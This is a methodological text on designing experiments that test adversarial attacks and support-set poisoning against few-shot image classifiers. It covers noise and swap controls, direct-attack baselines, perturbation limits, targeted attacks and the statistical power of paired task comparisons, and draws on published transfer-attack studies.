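Every test needs a control that adds random noise of the same average size as the attack's perturbations. A second control would swap the attack's perturbations between images, which preserves their size and texture but breaks the match between each perturbation and its image. Any harm that remains under these controls comes from general damage to the images.

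The swap attack should alter the same photographs as the joint attack, but in the published experiment it altered different ones. To match them, the experimenter should first adapt the learner to a separate clean support set, then perturb each image in the real support set to fool the resulting classifier. The experimenter should also show the perturbed images to the target as queries. If they fool the target as queries but do little harm as support images, the swap attack is weak at the step where misclassified support images should produce a bad classifier.

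Experiments on transfer need a direct attack on the target as a baseline, because some targets are harder to fool than others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the success rate of the transferred attack by that of an attack computed on the target itself. Among their adversarially trained models, attacks from a Swin transformer fooled ResNet-50 on 7.0 per cent of images and ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, on 2.2 per cent, a threefold difference. Direct attacks succeeded on 32.2 and 14.2 per cent, so the transferred rates were 22 and 15 per cent of the direct rates, a much smaller difference.

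The direct attack should be the strongest available, even if the transferred attack used another method. OPS computed on the robust ConvNeXt fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 8.8 per cent of images. That is 66 per cent of the rate OPS achieved directly on ResNet-50, but only 27 per cent of the rate projected gradient descent achieved there.

For poisoned support sets, it makes sense to subtract the noise control from both figures:

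$$\text{share that transfers} = \frac{h_{\text{transfer}} - h_{\text{noise}}}{h_{\text{direct}} - h_{\text{noise}}}$$

If noise alone did 4 points of harm in the invented example, the share would be $(12-4)/(30-4) = 31$ per cent, compared with 40 per cent without the correction.

### How test protocols distort transfer

Large perturbation limits can make transfer look better than it is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured an average transfer rate of 71.9 per cent for OPS from an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255, a common limit. At 4/255 the rate was 14.3 per cent, although the attack still fooled the surrogate on 96.4 per cent of images. They argue that much of the success at the larger limit may come from distortion that would cause errors in any model.

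The drop alone doesn't establish this, because smaller changes should do less harm anyway. Plain projected gradient descent also reached only 6.2 per cent at 16/255, so distortion of that size is evidently not enough by itself, unless OPS distorts pictures in a more damaging way. The concern is more serious for the experiments on Simple CNAPs, which used a limit of 0.3, about two to five times the one Wang, Zheng and colleagues consider too large.

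A targeted attack is another safeguard, because general distortion rarely produces one chosen wrong label. For support sets, the attacker could try to make the learner label every wren a finch. However, the perturbation limit must be large enough for some attacks to succeed. OPS reached a targeted transfer rate of 11.7 per cent at 16/255 but only 0.3 per cent at 4/255, where nearly all the attacks scored zero and no comparison was possible. Comparison is also difficult when white-box accuracies are near zero, so the experimenter should pick a limit at which the direct attack leaves the learner some accuracy, and should report the loss as well.

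Wang, Zheng and colleagues also count only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack, so that existing errors aren't mistaken for successful attacks. In few-shot learning, whether a learner classifies a query correctly depends partly on which support images happen to be chosen. Some queries that pass this filter would therefore fail with another support set, and the noise control should use the same filtered queries to measure how many.

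The choice of surrogate can also bias results in the other direction. Fenaux and colleagues estimate that benchmarks that use only undefended surrogates underestimate how much accuracy defended models can lose under attack, by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. Poor transfer from a single undefended surrogate may therefore be due more to the surrogate than to the attack.

The experimenter should save the altered images as ordinary image files and reload them before testing. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. Rounding shifts each value by at most half a brightness level, but that might be enough to break an attack that depends on very fine detail.

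### How many tasks and how many models

Some few-shot tasks are much harder than others, and the hard ones tend to be hard for every method. The experimenter should therefore run both attacks on the same tasks and analyse the difference within each task. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.675 between two learners' accuracies across tasks. In its 135 comparisons between methods, paired tests of this kind were conclusive in 94, while comparisons of separate confidence intervals were conclusive in 57.

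If accuracy varies between tasks with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference $d$ is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{d^2}$$

for an 80 per cent chance of detection at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The intervals that Lafargue and colleagues report for the harder image collections imply a $\sigma$ of about 10 points. With $\rho = 0.675$, detecting a 2-point difference takes 128 tasks. Without pairing it takes 392 for each attack. Correcting for eleven comparisons, as many as there were of the joint attack's lead, raises the paired figure to about 220. Testing whether a remedy changes the lead by 2 points takes roughly twice as many tasks as detecting the lead, because two noisy differences are involved. Accuracies under attack may correlate less closely than clean ones, so a pilot run should estimate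 $\rho$ first.

Each task should count once, however many query sets the experimenter uses to measure it. Oldewage and colleagues seem to have counted tasks more than once, which would make their white-box intervals too narrow. They report clean accuracy on ILSVRC 2012 as 52.2 ± 0.2 over 500 tasks, which would mean a standard deviation between tasks of only 2.3 points, but elsewhere in the paper they give the model's accuracy on that dataset as 55.1 ± 1.1. Treating up to 50 query sets per task as independent would shrink an interval by up to a factor of seven, enough to explain the difference in width.

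Reusing images across tasks causes a similar error. Lafargue and colleagues show that the usual confidence intervals account only for drawing new tasks from the same images. For one method on a small texture dataset, the interval was ±0.51 points when tasks could share images and ±4.66 points when they could not. If tasks cannot share images, the crossed design uses them up quickly. With five classes, each needing five support images, five replacement support images, 15 seed queries and 15 fresh queries, one task takes 200 images, so a test set of 10,000, such as CIFAR-100's, yields only 50 tasks. A larger dataset would help, as would fewer queries, since Lafargue and colleagues found that about five queries per class gave the narrowest intervals for tasks with five support images per class.

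Testing on more tasks can't make up for testing too few models. If harm varied between retrained copies with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over five copies would have a margin of error of about 5 points, even with unlimited tasks. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 18 copies. The published transfer experiments used one separately trained target.
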